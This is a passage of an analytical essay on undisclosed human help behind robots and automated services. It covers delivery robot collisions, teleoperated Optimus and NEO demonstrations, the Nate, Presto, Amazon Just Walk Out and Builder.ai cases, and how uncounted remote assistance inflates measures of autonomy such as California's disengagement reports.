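In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its US campus operations and concentrate on delivering groceries and hot food in cities. Its record includes deliveries on more than 65 campuses, so it may be an imperfect guide to how often the robots will need help on busier streets.

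### What supervisors look at

Research on operators distinguishes between people who watch continuously and people who respond to alerts. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied continuous watching. They tracked the eyes of 12 volunteers while each watched recorded video of two indoor robots for eight minutes, with each robot shown from three camera angles.

The volunteers concentrated on some of the six views and neglected others. Fine gripper movements and purposeful actions drew their eyes from one robot to the other more often than the duration of those actions would predict. Driving around and standing idle drew them less. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the volunteers' agreement about which actions attracted attention was 0.24 overall, and between 0.54 and 0.70 within groups who had watched the same type of scene. Attention therefore seems to depend heavily on what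 the robots are doing.

One volunteer reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it appeared to discover an object. In a delivery fleet, an operator who reacted this way would lose attention just when a robot needed help. This is a reason to have software alert operators rather than rely on them to notice. But an operator who responds to an alert must quickly work out what led up to it.

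The study is small, and its volunteers were not working operators. They also had to talk aloud as they watched, which may have affected where they looked. The study is better evidence about the limits of attention in general than about delivery company staff.

When the study's volunteers later explained why they had looked away from a robot, several doubted their own explanations. One volunteer could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". An operator interviewed after a collision may have the same difficulty, so a recording of their screen and commands is likely to be more reliable than their recollection.

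### Collisions with no known driver

People who see a delivery robot hit something usually cannot tell whether software or a person was driving. They depend on the company to explain, and in 2025 and 2026 companies varied in how fully they answered that question.

At about 6 pm on October 26, 2026, in Tallinn, Estonia, a Starship robot making a delivery for the platform Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported nine injuries. The transport company's figure was "up to nine", according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

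Starship attributed the error to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals for pedestrians and vehicles. This suggests that software misread a light, although the same conditions could mislead a person looking through the robot's camera. The transport company alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship replied that, according to its telemetry, the robot "was moved" out of danger and then waited at the roadside for several minutes. It is unclear from this wording whether the software, a remote operator or a passer-by moved it. The answer matters mainly for establishing whether anyone at Starship knew about the collision at the time, and much less for explaining its cause.

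Serve gave a more direct answer about a widely viewed video in which one of its robots repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles. Rojas reports that, according to the company, the robot was not being remotely controlled when it hit the scooter. Serve said a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had caused the robot to get in the man's way. If Serve read its records correctly, no one was driving the robot remotely, but a supervisor may still have been watching or been able to stop it after the first bump.

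In its annual report, Serve tells investors that it has not experienced "material safety incidents". Serve judges which incidents are serious enough to be material, so the statement does not show how many collisions have occurred. Serve also acknowledges in the report that incidents involving delivery robots and people with disabilities have led some jurisdictions to ban or restrict the robots.

Two of Coco's incidents are less clear. In one, at the end of February 2026, a robot crashed into a garden in East Hollywood, uprooted plants and, according to the homeowner, drove away with part of her fence attached. Robotics 24/7's *Coco Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries* reports that the company had not responded when the local station KTLA first published the story. One might expect a person watching through the camera to have stopped, but a pilot with a poor view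 of the wheels might also have kept driving.

On August 31, a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company said an error caused several robots to reroute at the same time as they left their station. A "deployment error" could be a dispatcher's mistake or a fault in the software that assigns routes. In either case, the problem lay in how Coco managed the fleet, so identifying who was steering each robot would not have revealed it.

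Lawsuits may produce better evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over its logs. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, July 2026) describes a woman who alleges that a robot repeatedly struck and injured her, and a New Jersey cyclist who planned to sue Uber and another company over an alleged collision. The rules for pavement robots vary by place, including the rules on what a company must record.

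Bystanders also help these robots. Rojas cites research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot and one walked with their arms around it after it started moving again. A company that counts only its own staff's interventions would record such a trip as unaided.

### Optimus and NEO

A humanoid robot can seem more independent than a wheeled delivery robot, particularly if it talks. On October 10, 2024, Tesla held its "We, Robot" event at a film studio in Burbank, California, where its Optimus humanoids mixed with the guests. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told the crowd that the robots would "walk among you" and serve drinks at the bar. The robots did both, and also played games and held conversations. Musk did not say on stage that people were helping to operate them.

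Some guests asked the robots whether people were controlling them. In a video from the event, a voice from one robot acknowledged that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg reported a few days later, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Tesla staff had remotely controlled many of the interactions, but that the robots had walked using their own software.

Tesla therefore concealed the human help from most of its audience by leaving it out of the presentation, though some people who asked learned of it. The event still showed that the robots could walk through a crowd without falling, which is difficult. But the conversation and bartending that made them seem intelligent depended on people.

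Musk had been more open that January, when he posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt and added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The question of whether people were controlling Optimus came up again in December 2025, after one of the robots fell over at a Tesla event in Miami. In a video of the fall, the robot raises both hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and topples backwards. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had removed a virtual reality headset without disconnecting first. That is plausible, since the gesture would otherwise be pointless, but it would only show that a person was controlling this robot at that moment.

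The robotics company 1X disclosed its use of human operators when it put NEO, a humanoid for the home, on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. It told buyers that if NEO could not do a chore on its own, they could schedule a session in which an employee would guide it remotely. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch and reported that a person in a virtual reality headset had controlled it in every task she saw, including putting three items in a dishwasher, which took about five minutes.

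Disclosure matters more in a home because the operator can see inside it. 1X said owners would have to approve a session before an operator could connect, and that owners could blur people in the picture and mark areas as off limits. Owners can't make those choices unless they know that the operator exists.

The two companies used much the same control methods, but they told their audiences different things. A guest in Burbank may even have watched a more capable machine than Stern did. 1X was open at the launch that some chores would need an operator, but buyers did not know how many, or how quickly that number would fall.

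### Teleoperation as training data

Companies also have a practical reason to put people in control of robots, because teleoperation produces recordings that pair what a robot's sensors detected with the right movement to make next. Language models can learn from the vast amount of text people have already written, but there is no comparable store of these recordings for robots to learn from.

In the simplest method, called behaviour cloning, a person controls the robot through a task many times. The system records each observation, such as the camera images and joint positions, and the action the operator took. Training then adjusts a model, usually called a policy, so that its output for each observation comes as close as possible to the operator's action. Afterwards the policy runs without the operator, computing each movement from the sensor data.

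A well-known weakness of this method is that errors can build up. A small error takes the robot into a position that the operator never encountered during the recordings, where the policy is more likely to make another error. One remedy is to let the policy run and have a person take over when it goes wrong. The correction helps the robot recover and provides a training example of what to do in a situation that the policy handles badly.

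Remote help during paid work can therefore also serve as training. Coco planned its business this way, and in its 2026 announcement Rash credited "human-in-the-loop learnings" with improving the fleet. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told Stern that the company could not improve NEO without data from its customers' homes.

Using a teleoperator is therefore poor evidence of deception, and a robotics company with no teleoperation would be unusual. A company misleads people when it presents the operator's skill as the software's. The training argument explains why a company collects data, but collecting data doesn't guarantee that the software will become good enough to replace the operator, or that it will do so by a given date. In 2019, Kiwi's robots worked without people most of the time, but the company judged that it still needed human operators.

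### What a demonstration video shows

An unedited video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the robot's motors are strong enough to fold that shirt, its fingers can grip the cloth, and some form of control, human or software, can coordinate them. A teleoperated demonstration provides this information about the hardware just as well as an autonomous one.

Viewers often can't tell from a video whether a person or software chose a robot's movements. Smooth motion can come from a skilled operator or a well-trained policy, and pauses may come from a slow connection or slow software. Some clues can reveal teleoperation, such as the operator's hand that viewers spotted at the edge of the picture in Tesla's shirt-folding video. The absence of such clues doesn't rule it out, because the operator may be in another building.

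A viewer also can't tell how often the robot succeeds. If a company films twenty attempts and publishes the best one, the video shows only that the robot can succeed. It may have failed the other nineteen times, which would make it useless in a kitchen. A single continuous shot at normal speed rules out some editing tricks, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before it or whether the robot had practised with that particular shirt.

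A live audience can learn more by changing the task. If a guest crumples the shirt, moves the table or hands over a towel, a robot replaying recorded movements will probably fail, but a remote operator will cope easily. Disconnecting the robot from every network tests for a remote operator. If the robot keeps working, nobody is steering it remotely, but it may be replaying recorded movements, so the two tests are most useful together. A robot that stops when disconnected does not necessarily have an operator, because its software may run on a distant server.

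A label stating how a company controlled the robot would save viewers from having to work most of this out, provided that the company defined its terms. "Autonomous" could mean that nobody touched the controls during the shot, or that nobody gave the robot any instruction after the task began. Coco's and Starship's announcements are similarly ambiguous, and a pedestrian who films one of their robots on the pavement has even less information than the audience in Burbank, who could ask how the robots were controlled.

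## Services sold as automated and performed by people

Human work is easier to hide in a software service than in a robot. A person who taps "buy" in an app or orders at a drive-through sees only the result, which can look the same whether software or a distant worker produced it. Several companies have been accused of crediting software with work that people did. US authorities brought charges or issued an order in two of these cases.

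People can support an automated service in three ways, which news reports often confuse. Suppose a restaurant offers automated drive-through ordering. In **live work**, a person enters the order while the customer waits. In **review**, a person checks orders the software has taken and corrects mistakes. In **labelling**, a person marks old recordings with what each customer ordered, so that engineers can use the recordings to train the software.

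The three kinds of work differ in what happens when people stop doing them. Without live workers, the drive-through cannot take orders. Without reviewers, it keeps running but gets more orders wrong. Without labellers, it serves today's customers just as well, though the software improves more slowly. A claim that software takes the orders by itself is therefore false if the service relies on live workers, but it can be true if people only label data. Whether it is true of a service with reviewers depends largely on how often they have to step in.

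### Nate's purchasing assistants

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to sell an app that could buy from any online shop with a single tap. AI was supposed to choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. Saniger pitched it to investors as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere", according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's civil *Complaint* (2025).

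Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time. The US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. MLex reported in December 2025 that Saniger had pleaded not guilty, so this account of Nate remains a set of allegations.

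In February 2020, an employee of one investment fund asked Saniger about the failure rate "today" and how often "a human needs to get involved". He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that Nate's target customers used most. He attached conditions, such as a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". These conditions make his answer imprecise, but it would still be misleading if people were completing virtually all the orders, as the SEC alleges.

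The same employee had tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' later orders quickly. A slow order might have revealed that people were processing the purchases, since Saniger had told another fund that the app took ten seconds on average.

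According to the US Department of Justice, Saniger restricted access within the company to the dashboard that showed its automation rate and called the data a trade secret. Secrecy alone would be weak evidence of fraud, because robotaxi companies also keep their rates of remote help confidential. But Saniger is accused of giving investors a false rate while hiding the real one. In June 2021, an employee messaged him that the rate was "essentially zero".

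Nate did automate a significant portion of its orders from the autumn of 2021, but its bots worked only on the websites they had been trained on. Saniger had dismissed such bots in his pitch to investors because they crashed whenever a shop changed its design. By that autumn, Nate had sold about $42 million of shares, and Saniger had sold another $3 million of his own.

The news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Nate then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC also wants to bar him from serving as a director or officer of a public company. Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton point out in *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) that the case extends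 to private fundraising. "AI washing" means false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI.

### Presto's order takers

The official record is firmer on Presto Automation, which sold a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) contains findings that Presto neither admitted nor denied when it agreed to an order.

Presto first installed its own speech technology in September 2022. The software transcribed a driver's spoken order and displayed the text to an agent in a country such as the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the driver. This version needed an agent for every order. A more advanced version, on trial at a few restaurants from June 2023, needed a person for about 70% of orders.

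Presto told investors in five registration statements that Presto Voice "eliminat[es] human order taking". It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. Investors had no way of knowing that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order typed entirely by a Presto agent in Manila could count as one without intervention. A restaurant owner might reasonably want this figure, because it shows how much work the system saves the restaurant's employees.

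One Presto executive warned colleagues in October 2022 against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that the company was quoting its automation rate to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

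Presto also failed to disclose that, until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's speech technology, which Presto described as its own. That supplier used human agents to some extent too, and Presto didn't know in detail how much they did.

Presto corrected its account only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. It disclosed the off-site agents in October 2023 and the 70% figure in November. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the trial and that agents handled every order at most of the other restaurants using its own technology. It added that its non-intervention rate with that technology averaged 85%, so the 95% figure was too high for those restaurants even by Presto's narrow definition. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* contrasted these disclosures with the company's August 2023 claim that it took over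 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations. The D&O Diary notes that the SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024.

### Just Walk Out and its reviewers

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology lets shoppers take goods and leave without visiting a till. Cameras and sensors track what each shopper picks up, and the system charges the shopper's account. In April 2024, The Information's *Amazon's Grocery Stores to Drop Just Walk Out Checkout Tech* reported that Amazon would remove the system from its Fresh supermarkets.

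Attention soon turned to an earlier report by the same news site. According to the summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, it stated that more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed. In mid-2022 there were about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, 14 to 35 times Amazon's target of 20 to 50. One shopping trip with several doubtful items could have led to several reviews, so people may have checked fewer than 70% of trips.

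Many retellings described the reviewers as working in real time. Entrepreneur, for example, described off-site "cashiers" who watched on video as people shopped. In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), Jon Jenkins, the Amazon vice president in charge of the technology, said it was "completely not true" that people watched live shoppers. He said staff in India watched some videos "after the fact" to train the software and helped check receipts in "a small percentage of cases". He said the team had "way less than 1,000" people.

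Amazon's denial that people watched shoppers live is consistent with the reported review rate, because the original report concerned labelling and review. The two sides disagree about how much review there was. An Amazon spokesperson said that "a small minority" of visits were reviewed, but the company offered no number to replace the 700. They may also have been describing different years, as the reported rate was nearly two years old by then. No court or regulator is known to have settled the question.

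The company's explanations also differ in what they include. In a post on its website, Amazon (2024) describes associates who label data and states that algorithms handle receipts "automatically". Jenkins acknowledged that people checked some of those receipts, and the spokesperson said they did so when the technology could not determine what a shopper had taken. In such cases the employee does work that the software could not, even if the shopper has already left. A shopper who read only the website might think that people had no part in any receipt.

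Amazon said it withdrew Just Walk Out from its supermarkets because customers with a full trolley want to see a running total, which its Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen, can show them. In January 2026 the company announced that it would close its physical Go and Fresh shops, which by then numbered 15 and 57 respectively, according to Fortune (2026). By Amazon's count, more than 360 sites run by other businesses still use Just Walk Out. The closures are therefore poor evidence that the technology never worked, and they don't show how much human review it needs now.

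### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. When the company became insolvent in May 2025, news outlets around the world reported, apparently falsely, that Natasha was 700 engineers in India. A software newsletter that had repeated the claim interviewed former employees and published a correction, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*.

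According to *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a team of about 15 people had built a working code generator for Natasha, which used the language models GPT and Claude. Separately, Builder.ai paid outsourcing firms for 500 to 1,000 developers in India, Vietnam, Romania and other countries, who built apps for clients. The number 700 probably came from these developers. The *Financial Times* traced the viral claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

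The newsletter also argues that such a deception would have made no sense by 2024, because a language model could answer a request much faster than a developer, who would need many minutes to type the code by hand. This is persuasive for the code generator, but not for the company's early years, before such models could write useful code. According to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that human engineers did most of the coding. The former employees also had a reason to defend their work, since they feared the story would hurt their careers.

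Builder.ai did not entirely hide the developers who built what its clients ordered. Its 2021 marketing said, in the voice of its AI assistant Natasha, that "me and my network of geeks" would build the app. A client who read this knew that people were involved, though perhaps not how much of the work they did.

The accusations that brought the company down concerned money, and neither they nor a later criminal complaint establishes that people impersonated Natasha. According to press reports, the company had estimated its 2024 revenue at $220 million and later cut the figure to about $55 million. The US Attorney's office in Manhattan subpoenaed some current and former staff shortly before the insolvency (Combs, 2025). In April 2026 Indian authorities filed a criminal complaint against the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, over millions of dollars taken from a defunct electronics manufacturer, according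 to *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (Crosby, 2026).

In another case, in April 2026, US prosecutors charged the former chief executive and finance chief of the AI company iLearningEngines with fraud. They alleged that the company had invented almost all its customers and about 90% of its $421 million in revenue for 2023, according to a short news summary by Gupta (2026). This case is also easy to mistake for one of hidden labour, but the alleged fraud concerned fake sales rather than people doing work sold as automated.

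### When silence becomes a misstatement

US securities law does not require a company to tell investors everything about how it works, but the provision that the SEC applied to Presto prohibits omitting a material fact if the omission makes the company's statements misleading. Presto could have called its product "voice ordering" and reported how often restaurant staff stepped in, while stating clearly that the figure excluded its own agents. Instead, it claimed to eliminate human order taking, which made its silence about the agents misleading.

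A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. The SEC's best evidence of materiality came from an analyst who covered Presto's shares. The analyst had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no person of any kind was involved, and would have considered the truth material in rating the stock. The SEC also cites an asset manager who complained about Presto's disclosures, but those complaints were that Presto had only one commercial customer and no patented technology, so they are little evidence that investors cared about hidden workers.

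Investors care about the workers largely because of cost. A company that needs a person to enter every order must roughly double its workforce when its sales double, whereas the extra cost may be small if software enters the orders. In the Nate case, the SEC argues that the claims about neural networks mattered to investors because they concerned how "advanced and scalable" the technology was. The workers could matter much less to the value of Amazon, because one checkout system is a small part of its business.

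What the company's leaders knew also affects which laws apply. The main violation the SEC found at Presto required only negligence. One of the SEC's two claims against Saniger requires proof that he acted knowingly or recklessly, and the criminal charges require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that he intended to defraud. Evidence such as the message about a rate of "essentially zero" therefore matters much more in Saniger's case than it would have in Presto's.

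For customers, an omission usually matters if it would affect a reasonable person's decision to buy or use the service. Someone whose trainers arrive on time may not mind that a worker in the Philippines ordered them, but might mind that the worker could see their address or payment details. Amazon's shoppers could likewise object to employees watching video of them even if every receipt was correct. The SEC's actions against Nate and Presto protect investors and barely address these customer interests.

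### Human backup in early products

Companies commonly defend using hidden workers by arguing that new AI products need them. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* describes using human agents as a common way to train AI and keep it accurate. Amazon made a similar argument about its reviewers. The workers' decisions can also serve as training data, as teleoperators' movements do for robots.

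This is a good reason to employ the workers, but not to deny that they exist. Coco openly sold deliveries by piloted robots while it developed its autopilot, and Presto could have been as open with its investors. "Backup" was also the wrong word for the agents in Presto's original system, because the software was not designed to complete an order without one. Investors told that people are a backup will assume that the system usually works without them.

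Human agents can also make software look less capable than it is. Presto's later chief executive, Gee Lefevre, argued that the agents stepped in before the AI had a chance to finish an order, and that this limited what it could learn. The 70% of orders counted as needing an agent may therefore include some that the software would have got right. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later launched a version without remote agents, which hands an order to a restaurant worker only when the software detects that it cannot complete it. A count of interventions by restaurant staff would then cover all human interventions.

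## How uncounted human help inflates measures of autonomy

Presto's investors saw a "non-intervention" rate above 95% that did not count interventions by the company's own order takers. A robot company that reports how often its machines succeed can mislead in a similar way without making a false statement. A success rate combines tasks the software completed alone with tasks it completed after a person helped, and outsiders cannot separate the two without more data.

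### Observed success and unaided ability

Suppose a robot meets a long series of situations, such as crossings, parked vans and roadworks. Let *a* be the share it would handle alone. In the remaining situations it would fail without help. Let *d* be the chance that it requests help when it would otherwise fail, and *h* the chance that the help works. The observed success rate, *S*, is then:

*S* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *h*

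The second part of the sum is the failures that people prevented. Someone who knows only *S* has one equation with three unknowns, so an observed success rate of 99.3% is compatible with any value of *a* from zero, where a person rescues the robot every time it succeeds, to 99.3%, where people contribute nothing.

The table compares two imaginary robots with nearly the same observed success.

| | Weaker software, good help | Stronger software, poor help |
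|---|---|---|
| Situations handled alone (*a*) | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of requesting help when needed (*d*) | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that help works (*h*) | 98% | 70% |
| Observed success (*S*) | 99.31% | 99.35% |
| Failures if nobody helped | 10% | 1% |
| Needed requests per 1,000 situations | 95 | 5 |

For the weaker software, the sum is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.9931. For the stronger software, it is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 × 0.70, or 0.9935. A customer would notice no difference, although the weaker software would fail ten times as often without human help.

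The gap widens over a whole trip. If a trip contains 20 independent situations, then with help both robots complete about 87% or 88% of their trips. Without it, the stronger software would complete 82%, and the weaker software only 12%.

A shortage of operators would also affect the two robots very differently. If help became half as likely to work, the weaker software's failure rate would rise from 0.7% to 5.3%, while the stronger software's would rise only from 0.65% to 0.8%. Waymo's cars faced such a shortage in the San Francisco power cut. A fleet's success rate on ordinary days is a poor predictor of how it will perform during a shortage.

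The formula leaves out help that makes things worse, as the agent's wrong answer did in Austin. It also counts every failure equally, whether the robot blocks a pavement for a minute or hits someone.

A company could narrow the uncertainty by also reporting the share of situations in which a person helped and the robot then succeeded. Subtracting that share from *S* leaves the share in which the robot succeeded without help, and *a* can't be lower than this. It may be higher, because some of the help may have been unnecessary.

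### What staffing figures can bound

Even when a company withholds its help rate, the number of remote agents limits how much help they can give. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars, so the agents could help each car for an average of at most 84 seconds per hour, or 2.3% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every car is on the road and that 70 agents are on duty and working for the whole hour. The ceiling would double to 168 seconds per car if only half the cars were driving, and would halve if the agents were busy only half the time.

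Waymo's mileage suggests that many of its cars are idle at any given moment. Four million miles a week averages only about 8 mph around the clock for each of the 3,000 cars. If a car on the road averages 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are driving at once, and the ceiling is 159 seconds per car-hour, or 4.4% of driving time.

Dividing the agents' time by miles or rides avoids guessing how many cars are on the road. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds a week. Over more than four million miles and 400,000 rides, that is at most 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile, or 106 seconds per ride.

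These ceilings are low enough to rule out a fleet that people mostly steer remotely, provided each agent handles one car at a time, but much too high to show that help is rare. At five seconds per answer, 10.6 seconds per mile would allow two answered requests per mile. At 30 seconds, it would allow one every three miles. Cruise's rate of one session every four to five miles would fit under either ceiling. Waymo's true figure is probably well below its ceiling, because agents who are always busy could not reply within seconds.

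Press reports have drawn firmer conclusions from the same numbers. Futurism calculated that there was one agent for every "41 or so vehicles" (the exact figure is nearly 43) and took this as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time. That is reasonable if control means moving the car, but the software may still depend on a one-word answer like the one in Austin, which takes very little time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which suggests that each agent supervises a group of cars, although Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously.

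### Four measures of one fleet

Companies and critics could measure human help in several ways, and the choice can greatly change the apparent result. For example, a fleet of 100 cars might drive 10,000 miles in 500 hours and complete 1,000 trips. Its software sends 2,000 requests for help but resolves 1,500 of them before anyone answers. The two agents on duty handle the other 500, which occur on 400 trips, and spend 20 seconds on each request.

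| Measure | Result | How it can mislead | How a company could improve it without better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | One every 5 miles | A check on whether the car is clean counts as much as a new path around a crash | Make the software request help less readily, or add easy motorway miles |
| Share of driving time under help | 0.6% | A two-second answer may decide what the car does | Hurry the agents, or leave out time spent waiting for them |
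| Share of trips helped | 40% | One quick confirmation counts as much as ten new paths | Leave out trips without passengers |
| Vehicles per operator | 50 | It reflects staffing more than need | Let cars wait longer, send out more roadside staff, or count parked cars |

The company could truthfully advertise that its cars drove without human help 99.4% of the time, even though 40% of trips needed an answer from a person. Leaving out trips without passengers would also remove some important cases, such as the Waymo car that was empty when it passed the school bus in Austin.

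The most dangerous way to improve a measure of autonomy is to make the software request help less readily. Suppose the weaker software from the earlier table requested help in only 50% of the situations where it would otherwise fail, instead of 95%. Needed requests would fall by nearly half, but failures would rise from 0.7% to 5.1% of situations. A falling help rate therefore indicates improvement only if failures have not risen too.

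The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies for a more informative measure, the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the vehicle's driving plan. This measure would exclude cleanliness checks and requests that the software resolved itself, but it might also exclude approvals. In one example in Motional's letter, a car stops at a confusing pick-up point and sends an agent its proposed plan. If the agent approves it, the plan has not changed, even though the car was waiting for a person's permission. A company that reported only altered plans could therefore leave out many occasions when its cars could not proceed alone.

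### What California's disengagement reports counted

For years, the best-known public measure of autonomy was the number of miles a car drove between disengagements. California has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements since 2014. The state regulation *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required it. Companies had to state whether the technology, a test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each one.

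A remote operator could therefore appear in the reports only for switching off the autonomous mode. Remote assistance leaves that mode on, so a human agent could repeatedly draw paths around obstacles without causing a reportable disengagement.

The reports also excluded cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for service beyond testing, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The nine million miles in the title cover all companies' tests on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog puts Waymo's share at 3,346,708 miles, less than the company's whole US fleet was driving in a week by February 2026.

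The rates of disengagements and remote sessions can differ by a factor of thousands. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported about 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise in the year to November 2020. Three years later, Cruise's cars had a remote session every four to five miles. The periods and the type of driving differ, so the gap doesn't show that Cruise's reports were false, but it does show that miles per disengagement can greatly overstate how far a car travels without human help.

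The definition may also explain why the former Waymo operator's 30 interventions a day did not match the 21 disengagements the company reported for 2020. If he was giving advice, his interventions would not have counted. The reports also left out driving in other states. But according to the senator's footnote, the operator said he had to "disengage" the system, which does not describe giving advice, so the discrepancy remains partly unexplained.

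Disengagement counts were unreliable even for cars with a test driver on board. The Robot Report noted that each company decided what to count. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV later described the rule more broadly than the regulation's wording, writing that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the regulation's wording could have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed this description, even if their cars performed equally well.

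The department warns against using the reports to compare companies. Comparing one company's results across years avoids only some of the problems. Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treated this as a reason to doubt the company. Worse software would explain the drop, but so would using harder test routes or telling test drivers to take over sooner.

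California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed cars and defined a disengagement to include any occasion when "a human intervention is needed". It would also have separated the miles each company's cars drove under human control from those driven by software. The governor vetoed the bill on September 27, 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024).

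The bill would have added some remote help to the record, though perhaps not much. It did not define "human intervention", and a company could have argued that its agents' advice was useful but not needed. A car following a path drawn by an agent would probably still have counted as under the software's control, so the mileage figures would not have reflected remote assistance at all.

According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), companies wanted less disengagement reporting. They argued that it had little connection with safety, and that disengagements, failures and immobilised vehicles all described essentially the same event, a car reaching a minimal risk condition. The department agreed to abolish the reports, and the failure reports that replace them cover takeovers by test drivers. The companies' criticism of the old measure was largely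 justified, but their argument about duplication does not apply to remote assistance, because an agent's timely answer may keep a car moving so that it never reaches a minimal risk condition.

### Precautionary requests

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Interiano, answering for Aurora, wrote only that the frequency "varies". Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to judging its software, since some are precautionary and most need no answer.

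Extending the earlier formula supports Waymo's point. Let *p* be the chance that a robot requests help in a situation it could have handled alone. It then requests help in (1 − *a*) × *d* + *a* × *p* of all situations. If the stronger software is cautious enough that *p* is 10%, it requests help in 10.4% of situations, while the weaker software, which makes no precautionary requests, does so in 9.5%. The more capable robot would therefore look more dependent on people.

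A company may also have little reason to reduce such requests. Vogt defended Cruise's rate of help partly by pointing to "how useful it is to have humans review things in certain situations", as quoted by Teslarati. If a review takes a few seconds and occasionally prevents a mistake, removing it could lower the rate of help but make the service worse.

But Waymo's other statements weaken its case for secrecy. In its letter to the senator, the company credits software improvements for the fall in requests per mile and warns that the data he asked for would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. Data that reveals engineering progress must also reveal something about how well the software performs. Waymo could reply that the raw count is uninformative and only the more detailed figures are sensitive, but the detailed figures would show whether its requests are mostly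 precautionary. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

A request for help that ended before an agent replied does not always show that the car could have managed alone. The software may have worked out a safe path, or a delivery truck blocking the street may have driven away. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how long the car stood still and what changed while it waited.

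The best evidence would be a log of each request that includes the car's plan when it sent the request, the agent's answer and what the car did next. Engineers could then replay the scene in simulation without the answer. A random sample of requests would be enough. If experts reviewed 1,000 and found that the car had needed help in 50, the share for all requests would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. For cars that had stopped somewhere harmless, a company could also withhold some answers at random and count how many cars moved off safely by themselves, though passengers might wait longer.

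Such tests would show how much of the requested help was necessary and how often it worked, but not how often a car failed without requesting help, because a log of requests does not record those failures. To estimate *d*, investigators would also need records of the stops, traffic violations and collisions in which the car never contacted an agent.

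## Finding the cause when a human and a machine share control

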